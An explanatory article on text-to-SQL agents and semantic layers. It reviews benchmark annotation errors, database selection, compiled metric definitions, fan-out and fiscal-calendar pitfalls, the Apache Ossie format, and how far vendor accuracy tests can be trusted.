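The person who wrote that note had access to the database, and BIRD's process included independent double annotation and expert review. About 58% of the faulty examples in each test set involved a similar misunderstanding of the data or the schema. BIRD's annotators had labeled one column "unuseful" although it distinguished schools from school districts, so queries about schools also counted districts. In four of the Spider queries, a join or similar operation multiplied rows, as in the parcel query for Product X.

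A faulty query can also return the right result if the data happens not to expose the error. A BIRD query about the slowest lap in a Formula 1 race sorted the times as text, which places "11:00" before "2:00". The query gave the right result until the researchers added a lap of just over 11 minutes. A query on company data can likewise start returning wrong results when an unusual record is added.

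This audit defines "error" broadly, including questions with several reasonable readings and seven Spider questions that omitted a required output format. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers corrected a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD's development set, of which 48 needed some correction and 41 needed new SQL. They then retested 16 text-to-SQL systems on the sample.

Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. One of the four lost credit partly because it had counted duplicate rows, the same mistake the annotators had made. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to a tie for first, while the system that had been first fell to seventh. The original and corrected rankings were only weakly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order).

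A system that scores 80% on BIRD may therefore get fewer than one question in five wrong, or its score may be inflated because it learned to reproduce the annotators' habits. The same doubt applies to BIRD's human score of 92.96%, which came from data engineers and students. For Spider 2.0-Snow, the audit used the reference queries from August 2025. The benchmark's team updated them that October, so the newest scores may be somewhat more reliable, but it's unclear how many errors remain.

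### Choosing among many databases, and asking which one

Text-to-SQL tests usually specify which database to use, but in a company with dozens of databases, the agent has to choose. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) measured how well agents do this on 815 tasks, using catalogs that describe between 11 and 166 databases, 66 on average. For 618 of the tasks, the agent must use several databases together.

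In one task, the user asks about the vocals in a song that shares its title with a film, and identifies the film only by its rental fee and the number of copies in stock. The agent must query the film database to find the title, *Badlands*, and then use that title to query the song database. An agent that finds both databases will still fail if it doesn't use the title from the first query in the second.

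The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and could search the catalog repeatedly, named exactly the right set of databases for 60.55% of tasks. The same model did so for 23.74% of tasks when it worked from a fixed selection of catalog information, though it also had less evidence and fewer steps. When agents also had to say how the databases should work together, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 34.66%.

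Agents succeeded even less often when they also had to run the queries correctly. In one configuration, Claude Opus 5 chose the right databases for about 480 of the 815 tasks, also planned the workflow correctly for 282 of those, and completed it for 94. In the best realistic configuration, which allowed one clarifying question, the agent fully completed 16.99% of tasks.

These scores probably understate what the agents could do. An agent had to match one particular workflow, including a label for its type, and the test didn't check the final answer to the user. Some requests omitted conditions that the reference queries imposed. The benchmark also took 254 tasks from BIRD and may have inherited some of its errors. Still, the 40% failure rate in choosing databases is much higher than the 11% of wrong answers that Ma and colleagues traced to wrong data. Agents often pick the wrong databases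 when they have 66 to choose from instead of a handful of described tables.

Agents find the right databases more often when they can ask about an ambiguous request. In 105 tasks, the request had two possible meanings that needed different databases, and the researchers tested the agent on both. An agent that never asked could be right for at most one of the two meanings, or 50% of the time, but such agents found the right databases only 18% to 20% of the time. Allowing one clarifying question raised this to between 58% and 61%, a gain of about 40 percentage points for every model tested.

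A program simulated the user and replied only when the agent's question addressed the actual ambiguity. Real users are less predictable, and some won't know the answer. The sales director could quickly say whether a question means calendar or fiscal quarter, but might not know which of two `orders` tables finance trusts.

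## How a semantic layer turns a question into a query

A semantic layer settles choices like these in advance and, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), limits the joins and filters a query may use. It consists mostly of mundane decisions. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) gives examples: which table is authoritative for online sales and which for all channels, whether "region" means the customer's or the store's, and whether "last quarter" counts back from today or from the latest date in the data.

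A company can put such decisions in a document for the agent to read, but the agent still writes the SQL and may get the formula wrong. In a stricter design, the agent only picks items from a list, and a compiler, an ordinary program with no language model in it, writes the SQL.

### From a list of metrics to SQL

For the Product X question, the stored definitions might look like this:

```yaml
tables:
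  orders:
    key: order_id
    links:
      product_id: products    # each order has one product
      order_date: calendar    # each order has one date
  products:
    key: product_id
    dimensions: [name]
  calendar:
    key: date
    dimensions: [fiscal_quarter]

metrics:
  net_revenue: SUM(orders.amount - orders.refunded)
```

The notation is simplified, but commercial semantic layers store much the same information. A key is the column that identifies each row, and the links are the permitted joins. The `calendar` table has one row per date, with that date's fiscal quarter.

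The agent first calls a tool that lists the metrics and dimensions, with a description of each. It picks `net_revenue`. In dbt, a widely used tool for transforming warehouse data, the list of dimensions then shrinks to those that apply to the chosen metric, as Sadalage and Chandrasekaran note. The agent then fills in a short request. This one is adapted from the format that Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, use for their agent:

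```json
{
  "metrics":  ["net_revenue"],
  "filters":  ["products.name = 'Product X'",
               "calendar.fiscal_quarter = 'FY2027-Q3'"],
  "group_by": []
}
```

The compiler replaces `net_revenue` with its formula, finds the tables that the two filters need, follows the links from `orders` to each of them, and writes the query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount - o.refunded) AS net_revenue
FROM orders AS o
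JOIN products AS p ON o.product_id = p.product_id
JOIN calendar AS c ON o.order_date = c.date
WHERE p.name = 'Product X'
  AND c.fiscal_quarter = 'FY2027-Q3';
```

The warehouse runs it and returns $3.5 million.

Two tables are often several joins apart, and different routes between them can mean different things. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Yi Ai, 2026) uses an insurance database in which one table connects people both to policies they hold and to policies they sold. The paper's definitions treat `HOLDS` and `SOLD` as separate links, and the compiler adds the matching condition to the query. Where several permitted routes remain, the agent reads a description of each and selects one. It can't name tables, columns or joins. If the software rejects its plan, the agent gets one more attempt in a fresh conversation that carries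 over only the reason for the rejection.

In *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), the model writes the SQL, and a program checks it for the approved formula, joins and filters before the query runs. The program sends any violations back to the model, up to three times. This allows more varied queries than a compiler does, but the checker has to recognize every way of writing a wrong query, whereas a compiler only has to write correct ones.

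### Counting an order twice

Suppose the `orders` table holds one order for $100, sent in two parcels, and one for $50, sent in a single parcel. Revenue is $150. Someone who also wants the shipping costs joins `orders` to `shipments` and gets three rows:

| Order | Order amount | Parcel | Shipping cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 1 | $6 |
| 1 | $100 | 2 | $4 |
| 2 | $50 | 1 | $5 |

The order amounts now add up to $250 because the $100 order appears twice. The shipping costs correctly add up to $15, which makes the wrong order total more believable.

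Databricks' *Dashboard relationships* describes the same problem with the same pair of quantities and calls it fan-out. A tempting repair is to add up only distinct amounts, with `SUM(DISTINCT amount)`. That gives $150 here, but if a third order for $50 arrived, the total would stay at $150. The safe method is to reduce the shipments to one row per order before joining them:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS revenue, SUM(s.cost) AS shipping_cost
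FROM orders AS o
LEFT JOIN (SELECT order_id, SUM(cost) AS cost
           FROM shipments
           GROUP BY order_id) AS s
  ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
```

This returns $150 and $15. The `LEFT JOIN` keeps orders that have not shipped yet, which an ordinary join would drop.

A compiler can detect the danger without looking at any data. The grain of a table is what one row stands for, expressed as the columns that identify the row. *Grain Theory* (2026) gives a rule for the grain *G* of a joined table, which for this example is

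$$G[\text{result}] = G[\text{orders}] \cup \big(G[\text{shipments}] \setminus \text{join key}\big)$$

Each row of `orders` is an order, and each row of `shipments` is a parcel within an order. The join key is the order number. Removing it from the grain of `shipments` leaves the parcel number, so each row of the result is a parcel within an order. This grain is finer than that of `orders`, so the join can repeat orders and inflate any total computed from them.

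Commercial products enforce versions of this rule. MetricFlow, dbt Labs' compiler, does not allow joins on a column whose values can repeat in both tables. According to Snowflake's *Querying semantic views*, a query can combine a metric only with a dimension whose table is no finer-grained than the metric's own. Revenue by delivery carrier would break Snowflake's rule. The restriction is reasonable because if two carriers each delivered a parcel from the $100 order, someone has to decide how to split the $100 before revenue by carrier can be calculated.

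These checks rely on what the author of the definitions declared. Databricks, for instance, treats a join as many-to-one unless the author states otherwise. If a loading error puts Product X into the `products` table twice, the approved query above returns $7.0 million. A routine test for duplicates in the key column would catch this error.

People who write SQL professionally also miss fan-out. Yi Ai found that two of the 44 reference queries in a public insurance benchmark can double-count this way, as can the four faulty Spider queries.

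### A third quarter with the wrong months

If a company's fiscal year starts in month *s*, then month *m* falls in fiscal quarter

$$q = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{(m - s) \bmod 12}{3} \right\rfloor$$

With a February start, *s* is 2. July gives 1 + ⌊5/3⌋ = 2, August gives 1 + ⌊6/3⌋ = 3, and October gives 1 + ⌊8/3⌋ = 3. The third quarter is therefore August to October. A data team can calculate the quarter once for every date and store it in the `calendar` table, so agents don't have to repeat the calculation.

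Sadalage and Chandrasekaran get the fiscal dates wrong in an example meant to show what a semantic layer is for. They state that the fiscal year starts in February, but their query uses July 1 to September 30, which they call the right fiscal-calendar dates. For Product X, those months would give $3.0 million instead of $3.5 million.

The example has other gaps. The article describes revenue as excluding returns, but its formula subtracts discounts, not returns, so it is correct only if the order amounts already exclude returns. The printed definition also has no fiscal calendar or link to the `products` table, so a compiler could not have produced the printed query from it.

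This error is easy to miss because most people take the third quarter to mean July to September, and every line of the query is valid SQL. To catch it, a reviewer would have to remember a fact from much earlier in the article and count the months. Real companies also review their definitions by reading them, and the reviewers usually already know what the file is supposed to contain. A better test is to compile the query for a past quarter and compare the result with the figure that finance published.

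A fiscal year's number can also differ from the calendar year. Snowflake's third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended in October 2026, and the imaginary company labels its quarters the same way. An agent that turned "Q3 2026" into `FY2026-Q3` would return sales from August to October 2025. The dimension's description should therefore give the calendar dates of each quarter.

### The right SQL for the wrong metric

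The compiler produces identical SQL every time if the request, the definitions and the compiler version are the same. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), who work for dbt Labs, make a stronger claim about the company's product in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. They write that if the model picks the right metric and dimensions, the query is guaranteed to be correct, and the layer "never silently returns wrong data."

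The guarantee holds only if the formula and the declared links are also right. The second claim is too strong, because an agent that picks `gross_revenue` when the director meant net revenue gets $3.8 million from flawless SQL, with no warning. Picking a metric is easier than writing SQL, but agents still make mistakes. In Ganz and Perigaud's trials, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about one in eight of the questions that the layer covered. Yi Ai more accurately says that the compiler does not prove business correctness, because the agent may select the wrong one of several permitted interpretations.

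Agents can also fail to notice that a metric doesn't exist. If nobody has defined customer lifetime value, an agent should say so, but it might improvise a metric from past orders instead. Pillai tested four models and found that rules enforced by code, such as required filters, held for all of them. But recognizing an undefined metric depended on the model's judgment, and even the strongest model sometimes got it wrong.

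A semantic layer covers only what someone has modeled. In the dbt Labs test, three of the eleven questions needed joins across more tables than MetricFlow supports, so it returned an error. Ganz and Perigaud consider an error better than a plausible wrong number, which is surely true for a figure going to the board. They then had a language model write three more tables, and the layer covered all eleven questions. Knowing the questions beforehand helped them, and a company deploying an agent won't have that advantage.

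The request format can also be too simple. The format Kim and colleagues use covers filtering, grouping and declared joins, but it can't express arbitrary subqueries or more advanced calculations across rows, such as some rankings and running totals. Their agent therefore compiles several small requests, copies the table names, column expressions and joins from the results, and writes the final query itself. This lets it answer much harder questions, but the compiler's guarantees don't cover the part the agent wrote. Mistakes in that part, such as in rounding or nested time periods, were among the recurring failures.

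Kim and colleagues warn that extending the layer after each failure can shift its descriptions from general facts about the data toward text that effectively contains the answers to known test questions. This would raise test scores without making unfamiliar questions easier to answer.

Ganz and Perigaud expect companies to combine the two methods, as does Yi Ai, with compiled queries for questions the layer covers and model-written SQL as a possible fallback for the rest. The director would receive a similar sentence either way, so the reply should include the method used to produce the figure.

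### When departments disagree about revenue

A compiler needs exactly one formula for each name, so a company writing a semantic layer has to settle disagreements that it may have avoided for years. When each department has its own dashboard, sales might report revenue of $3.8 million for Product X because it counts orders as customers place them, while finance reports revenue of $3.5 million because it subtracts returns.

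The company could adopt finance's definition of revenue. That would make the word consistent, but the sales department may have a good reason for its own figure, such as measuring demand before any goods are returned, and would probably keep calculating it in a spreadsheet the agent can't access. Alternatively, the company could store two metrics, `gross_revenue` and `net_revenue`. The agent would then have to decide which one a director means by "revenue" alone, so it would need a default or an instruction to ask. Pillai provides for both, with a glossary of ambiguous terms and a special reply the model uses to request clarification.

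Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend starting with these contested metrics, which they call both the biggest risk from agents and the quickest win. The claim about risk is convincing. Whether the win is quick depends on how soon the departments can agree, since editing the file is easy by comparison.

A shared definition also makes its own errors harder to notice. When someone changes a formula, every dashboard and agent that uses it changes too. This is the main attraction of the design, but it also puts the same error in all of them when the formula is wrong. Their figures then agree, so no conflict between departments prompts anyone to investigate. The definition therefore needs a named owner, and the company needs to keep old versions so that it can explain old figures.

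### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

A metric definition describes how to compute a number. An ontology describes what kinds of things exist in a business and how they relate, such as customers placing orders, orders containing products, and suppliers providing parts. It can also hold rules that define terms, such as Sadalage and Chandrasekaran's rule that an active customer is one who bought something in the last ninety days. A knowledge graph stores the individual things and their connections, for example that a particular customer bought a particular product. It often takes its categories from an ontology.

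| Question | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| What was net revenue by product last quarter? | A metric definition |
| Does a distributor count as a customer? | An ontology |
| Which products contain a part from this supplier, directly or inside another part? | A knowledge graph, or a query that can follow links repeatedly |
| How much revenue do those products bring in? | The graph to find the products, and the metric to add up their sales |

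The third question is difficult because nobody knows in advance how many steps the chain has. For example, a part may be inside a motor that is inside a pump. If the number of steps is fixed, an ordinary join is enough, as Sadalage and Chandrasekaran point out, so a company doesn't need a graph to find customers who bought Product X and left after a price change. SQL can also follow chains of unknown length without a graph, using recursive queries, but a semantic layer's compiler may not be able to write these, and the one that Kim and colleagues built cannot.

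In practice the categories overlap. Yi Ai starts from an ontology of the insurance business, adds metrics to it, and keeps a separate file that maps everything to tables. The approach is older than today's language models. Ai traces it to ATHENA, a 2016 system that translated a question into a query on an ontology and then into SQL.

Whether a company needs a separate ontology depends largely on what its agents do. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran argue that an agent that issues refunds must use the same definition of "customer" that is used to calculate revenue, and that the two definitions can diverge if "customer" is defined only inside the metrics file. Metric definitions with declared links are probably enough for an agent that only answers questions about revenue.

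### A shared file format

Many companies use several analytics products, each with its own semantic layer. A company with Snowflake and Microsoft's Power BI may have to define net revenue in both, and the two definitions can diverge when someone updates only one.

In September 2025, Snowflake, Salesforce, dbt Labs and other companies launched the Open Semantic Interchange, a project to create a common file format for metrics, dimensions and their relationships. They released version 0.1 in January 2026, according to the project's proposal to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. The foundation accepted the project for incubation, its trial stage for new projects, in June 2026. The project is now called Apache Ossie because other open-source projects already used the abbreviation OSI, but the format did not change.

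More than 50 organizations take part in Apache Ossie, though the core developers named in its proposal came from only three: Snowflake, Dremio and dbt Labs. In the summer of 2026, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Ossie (Incubating)* (2026) listed no official release and 12 people who could change the project's files. Microsoft backed the project in September 2026, while it was still incubating.

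An Ossie file resembles the definitions for Product X above. The sample on the Apache Ossie website defines `total_revenue` as `SUM(orders.amount)`, which at the imaginary company would include returned goods. If products share that formula through the common format, they will all report $3.8 million.

The definitions often don't transfer completely. dbt has been able to read Ossie files since version 1.12, but dbt Labs' *Apache Ossie semantic layer documents* explains that dbt drops metrics of any type it doesn't support and continues with a warning. An agent would then find the metric missing and might use a similar one.

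In *Microsoft & Snowflake’s Commitment to Apache Ossie*, wadecb (2026) promises on Microsoft's behalf that one Ossie file can become both a Snowflake and a Power BI model. Prologika's *Open Semantic Interchange (OSI) Reloaded* (2026), a consultant's blog post, reports that only tables and relationships carry over in the opposite direction, from Microsoft's models to Ossie. If so, the conversion leaves out the formulas, which are what the departments argued about.

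A company can currently use Ossie to copy simple definitions between some products, and it should check the copies. Although the proposal to Apache claims that the format has "effectively ended the era of isolated data silos," it lists a full language for metric formulas and a standard way to query them as future work.

### How far companies have got

Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research interviewed data leaders from 41 organizations in the first half of 2025 and held further discussions in early 2026. Wixom and colleagues report in *The Case for a Semantic Layer* (2026) that these leaders feel pressure to invest more in semantic technology, but that the practices behind a strong semantic layer remain underdeveloped.

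In a separate CISR survey of 349 executives in 2024, only 21% rated their organization's data curation as somewhat or very well developed. Data curation here includes maintaining the categories and relationships that describe a company's data, so it is broader than defining metrics, and the 21% is not the share of companies with a semantic layer. The survey also predates much of the recent growth in querying by agents.

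Of the 72 organizations with well-developed curation, 46% were effective at getting value from their data, against 14% of the 273 others. That is about 33 and 38 organizations, so more than half of the effective ones lacked well-developed curation. The same executives rated both their curation and their results, and an executive who is too optimistic about one is probably too optimistic about the other. A generally well-run company might also do well at both. CISR's patrons include Collibra, which sells software for managing metadata.

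The researchers' main example is Healthcare IQ, which analyzes purchasing data for hospitals. One hospital lists a product as "Sterile Gauze Pad, 4x4" and another lists it as "SG-44-STR". Healthcare IQ built dictionaries and rules that map both names to one standard product, and former hospital buyers and clinicians helped train the language software. This automated 80% of the work of adding a new hospital. But Healthcare IQ's whole business is organizing other people's data, and it has done this for 36 years. Most companies lack that experience and don't sell the resulting data as a product, which may be why Wixom and colleagues advise them to start with the data that their most important AI projects need.

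## Whether shared definitions make agents more accurate

Several groups have tested whether shared definitions make agents more accurate by giving a language model the same questions with and without the definitions. Accuracy was usually higher with the definitions, sometimes by more than 40 percentage points. But most of the testers sell semantic layers, and many of their tests changed something else along with the definitions.

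### The 2023 insurance test

In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about insurance claims and policies. They used 13 of the 199 tables in an industry-standard design. All three researchers worked for data.world, which sells knowledge-graph software.

In one setup, GPT-4 received the schema and wrote SQL. In the other, it received an ontology of the insurance business and wrote a query in SPARQL, the standard language for knowledge graphs. data.world's software translated that query into SQL, using a prepared mapping from the ontology to the tables. GPT-4 had no tools in either setup and couldn't look at the data.

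| Type of question | Schema and SQL | Ontology and SPARQL |
|---|---|---|
| Simple report, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculation, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple report, five or more tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| Calculation, five or more tables | 0% | 38.7% |
| All questions | 16.7% | 54.2% |

Some of this gap probably arises because the 13-table schema leaves out `Agreement`, which links a policy to the people who hold or sold it. Muller-Molina (2026), of the software company Bodo, points out in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* that four questions in a later 11-question version of the test need this link. GPT-4 had to guess the join when it wrote SQL, while the mapping supplied it in the other setup. A complete schema would have narrowed the gap without any ontology.

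dbt Labs made that 11-question version in November 2023 to test its own semantic layer, again with GPT-4. The layer could handle eight of the questions and got 83% of those answers right, according to dbt Labs' *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs*. It always failed on the other three, which needed too many joins. Counting all eleven, the layer scored 60.5% and direct SQL 32.7%.

Adding one description to the definitions turned several questions from always wrong to always right. But dbt Labs knew the test questions when it was improving its definitions, so the 83% is probably higher than the semantic layer would have scored on unfamiliar questions.

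### dbt Labs' 2026 test

In early 2026, Ganz and Perigaud repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Each model answered all eleven questions 20 times with each method. The last row of the table gives the scores with the three tables that a language model later added.

| Questions | Sonnet, direct SQL | Sonnet, layer | Codex, direct SQL | Codex, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight the layer covered | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
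| Three it did not cover | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All eleven | 64.5% | 72.7% | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| All eleven, with extra tables | 90.0% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

On the original schema, the semantic layer's overall lead was 8.2 points, less than the 9.1 points that a single question is worth. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) plays down the direct SQL scores on the three questions the layer didn't cover, attributing them to "whether the model happened to produce correct SQL". But Codex produced correct SQL in all 60 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its score.

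The overall score is also unfair to the layer because it penalizes an error message as much as a wrong number. Suppose a wrong number does as much harm as a right one does good, and an error message does neither. On the original schema, the layer then nets 72.7 points, and direct SQL nets 64.5 − 35.5 = 29 points if all its misses were wrong numbers. The layer's lead would grow from 8.2 points to 43.7.

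### How much the extra tables did

The three extra tables helped more than the semantic layer did. Alone, they raised direct SQL accuracy by 25.5 points for Sonnet and 19.6 for Codex, and adding the layer raised it by a further 8.2 and 15.9 points. When the layer was added first, it raised accuracy by 8.2 points for each model, and the tables then added 25.5 points for Sonnet and 27.3 for Codex.

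This is easy to miss because the article's opening summary compares the two methods without mentioning the extra tables. One reader on Ganz and Perigaud's discussion page assumed that the direct SQL scores came from the original schema. Anyone who assumes this would also attribute the tables' contribution to the layer.

Ordinary tidying might achieve less than tables made for these eleven questions. Asking each question 20 times also doesn't make the test broader. Sonnet's 62.5% is exactly five questions out of eight, and every Claude model got the same score at every effort setting in a smaller pilot. The models most likely got the same five questions right and the same three wrong each time.

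### Wrong answers on covered questions

Ganz and Perigaud's own scores contradict their claim that when the layer can answer a question, "it gets it right". With the extra tables in place, the layer covered every question, yet Sonnet still missed four of 220.

dbt Labs' *Comparing models and thinking effort* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did worse in the pilot, which ran each question five times per setting. On the eight covered questions, Opus scored 87.5% at two effort settings and 87.2% at the other two. Those scores correspond to 35 right out of 40 and 34 out of 39, or five misses at each setting. Failing the same question on all five attempts would produce this result.

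Ganz and Perigaud don't say whether these misses were wrong figures or error messages. Wrong figures would contradict the claim that the layer never silently returns wrong data, while error messages would mean that Opus failed to use definitions that other models used successfully.

### Definitions as plain text

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Michael Rumiantsau and Ivan Fokeev, who work for the semantic-layer vendor Cube, tested definitions without a compiler. They wrote 100 questions about a fictional retailer with 25 tables. Each model received the schema and wrote one query per question, with no tools and no second attempt. In half the trials, the prompt also contained a document of definitions. They give its size as 4 KB, but it has 8,969 characters, which is closer to 9 KB.

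They dropped one question because its reference query needed too much memory. The last two columns give the number of questions on which the document changed the result.

| Model | Schema only | With document | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The gains came from facts that a schema doesn't contain. The inventory table, for example, holds a stock count for each day. Models without the document often added up all the days and reported roughly 1,000 times the real stock. The data ends in 2009, but they also took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today, so they found nothing.

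Even with the document, almost a third of the questions got wrong answers. Many of those questions needed percentiles, correlations or complicated nested queries, and a few were ambiguous. Rumiantsau and Fokeev suggest adding more definitions, but Kim and colleagues' warning about tailoring definitions to test questions applies to that fix.

They also describe their result as a lower bound on what a compiled semantic layer could achieve. That doesn't follow, because a compiler can reject questions that a model could have answered, as dbt's did with three of eleven questions. They did not test a compiler, and they acknowledge that its extra benefit is an open question.

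They also did not test agents, except in an internal experiment that they mention among the paper's limitations. They report, without details, that an agent with tools and equivalent knowledge did no better than a model with the schema alone. If the result is right, writing good definitions is not enough, and how the agent receives them also matters.

### Separating the definitions from the tools

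The most informative test is in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* by Ye (2026), an independent researcher. Ye used DABStep, a set of questions from the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face about card payments. DABStep comes with a manual that explains how to calculate fees. Ye turned the manual into a file of definitions that agents could look up one at a time, using Ye's own open-source software.

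Ye then gave each agent one of four setups. In one, the agent had all the lookup tools but every definition was blank. The table shows accuracy on the harder questions.

| Setup | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Lookup tools, blank definitions | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
| Whole manual in the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
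| Lookup tools, real definitions | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

Filling in the blank definitions added 26 to 36 points. The tools and the instruction to use them added 14 to 15 points for the two stronger models and little or nothing for the others.

One question asked for the average fee on a credit transaction of €50. Some fee rules apply only to credit transactions, and others leave that field empty because they apply to everything. These two filters give different averages:

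```sql
-- Leaves out the rules that apply to everything: 0.353053
WHERE is_credit = true

-- Includes them: 0.352294
WHERE is_credit IS NULL OR is_credit = true
```

The agent with only the schema used the first filter, and so did the agent with the manual in its prompt, although the manual explains what an empty field means. The agent that looked up the definition got it right. Ye found the same pattern across 97 questions that each needed six such conditions. Agents with the lookup tools included all six in 39% to 98% of their answers, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 9% for agents with the manual.

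Ye thinks the difference arises because a rule is easier to apply when the agent has just received it than when it is in the middle of a 24,000-character prompt. That may be part of the reason, but the definitions also contained information missing from the manual. In some columns, an empty list means "applies to everything". This wasn't in the manual, but Ye worked it out from the data and added it to the definitions. Reversing that one detail changes the answers to 87 of the 97 questions.

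The test also shows that compiling the definitions helps weaker models most. Ye compiled the same definitions into views, which are saved queries that an agent can use like tables. The views gave the right answer to all 176 questions they covered. Agents that read the definitions and wrote their own SQL got 61% of these questions right with GLM, 63% with DeepSeek, 74% with Claude and 95% with GPT-5.6.

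Another 148 questions used the same fee rules but needed further reasoning, such as working out the effect of a change. The views couldn't answer any of these, and agents with definitions got between 46% and 60% right.

These gains apply to questions about fees, which made up 294 of the 332 harder ones. On the rest, the definitions had no detectable advantage over the manual. Definitions help when they contain the missing fact, which may also explain why table descriptions made so little difference on Ma and colleagues' Data Agent Benchmark, where much of the difficulty came from damaged data.

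Adyen doesn't publish the correct answers, so Ye reconstructed most of them from other entrants' results. The benchmark's own grading confirmed the main result for GLM, which scored 51.9% with definitions and 18.8% with the manual. When Ye repeated the GLM run with definitions, the overall score hardly changed, but 94 of the 401 questions were graded differently.

### Whether models can work out the meaning themselves

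Some people expect stronger models to make hand-written definitions unnecessary. MotherDuck argued that a model could learn what terms mean from a company's past queries. In one example, a user asks about patients with an "abnormal" level of an enzyme. The schema doesn't define "abnormal", but analysts had consistently filtered for values above 60.

In *Does "AI-Ready Data" simply mean "Good Data Modeling"?*, MotherDuck tested three models on 500 BIRD questions. According to axiussdc's *The 7-Table Fallacy*, they scored 94% to 95% with only the schema. MotherDuck concluded that well-named tables are themselves a semantic layer, but axiussdc objects that the result reveals little about large companies' databases. The score also depends on how MotherDuck treated faulty reference answers, which Jin and colleagues found in more than half of these questions. Still, dbt Labs' results support the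 idea that good tables can account for much of an agent's accuracy.

MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* describes how the company partly changed its position after trying DABStep. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% with the fee rules in the prompt and in the warehouse's own tables and views. It scored 100% on 445 questions when the rules were moved into a separate set of text definitions, which the agent looked up as needed. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of these definitions from the manual, then revised them after each round of wrong answers until no wrong answers remained.

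The 100% score therefore comes from the same questions that were used to shape the definitions. MotherDuck acknowledges this and warns that the definitions fit one model and might work less well with another. According to Ye, a related MotherDuck system answered 418 of 419 unseen questions correctly. But DABStep's 450 questions are variations on only 113 patterns, so many of the unseen questions would have followed the same patterns as the seen ones.

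Anthropic had less success with both of these shortcuts. When it gave its agents thousands of past queries to search, accuracy changed by less than a point, even though the files contained the answer to about 80% of the questions the agents got wrong. It also had a model write metric definitions from raw tables and query logs, but these did worse than a smaller set written by people because they preserved the ambiguities they were supposed to remove. MotherDuck's model had the advantage of a manual that stated the rules and a set of known answers to check against, both of which most companies would have to create.

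Muller-Molina reports accurate answers without hand-written definitions. Bodo's software examined the insurance data, described each column using a language model, and recorded how the tables connect. With a DeepSeek model, it answered all 220 of dbt Labs' test questions correctly, without the three extra tables. It made about 11 model calls per question and compared several candidate answers, so the descriptions may not fully explain the result. Muller-Molina gives dbt's best score as 98.2%, overlooking the 100% that GPT-5.3 Codex achieved. Since two very different systems have scored 100%, researchers can no longer use this test to distinguish between good methods.

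Stronger models infer more from a schema. The accuracy of direct SQL on the insurance questions rose from 32.7% with GPT-4 to 64.5% with the 2026 models. But on the 176 fee questions that Ye's views covered, GPT-5.6 got only 32% right from the schema alone, compared with 95% when it could look up the rules.

### Who wrote the definitions, and who sells them

In the tests with the largest gains, the people who wrote the definitions often knew what the questions would be.

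| Test | Who wrote the definitions | Had they seen the questions? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeda and colleagues | The researchers | Yes, they built both | data.world sells knowledge-graph software |
| Ganz and Perigaud | dbt Labs, with a language model for the extra tables | Yes | dbt Labs sells a semantic layer |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | An analyst who knew the data | Not in their final form | Cube sells a semantic layer |
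| Ye | Ye, from the benchmark's manual | No, according to Ye | None stated, but Ye wrote the software |

None of these tests gave credit for declining to answer, so an agent that reported having no definition of customer lifetime value would have scored the same as one that made up a number.

Vendors' marketing is less careful than their tests. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* lists dbt Labs' result among "independent" findings that agree with its own, although dbt Labs sells a competing product. O'Connor (2026), in *70-80% Accuracy Isn't Good Enough for Enterprise AI*, reports that direct SQL scored 0% on complex questions while the semantic layer from her company, Strategy, scored 100%. The whole test had 17 questions, and direct SQL got 88.2% of them right. That leaves two wrong answers, but the article lists three. The article also says a payout of $23,000 instead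 of $13,600 was inflated fivefold, when the factor is about 1.7.

AtScale's *How Anthropic’s AI Accuracy Went from 21% to 95%* credits a semantic layer with that improvement. The same article also says that Anthropic didn't build a true semantic layer, and that AtScale sells one. Anthropic attributes the rise to "skills", files of instructions that its agents read when needed. They include an instruction to try the company's semantic layer first, along with table descriptions, worked methods of analysis and a review procedure. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, credit the 95% to the semantic layer, the skills and a set of test questions together. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the metric definitions contributed.

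Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2024 test at Bayer, a drug company that does not sell semantic layers. GPT-4 answered 8.3% of 60 drug-safety questions correctly from the schema and 78.3% with a document about the business. With a smaller schema and no document, it still failed on 50% of the questions, which they take as proof that the document caused the improvement. On those figures, however, the smaller schema accounts for about 42 of the 70 percentage points gained.

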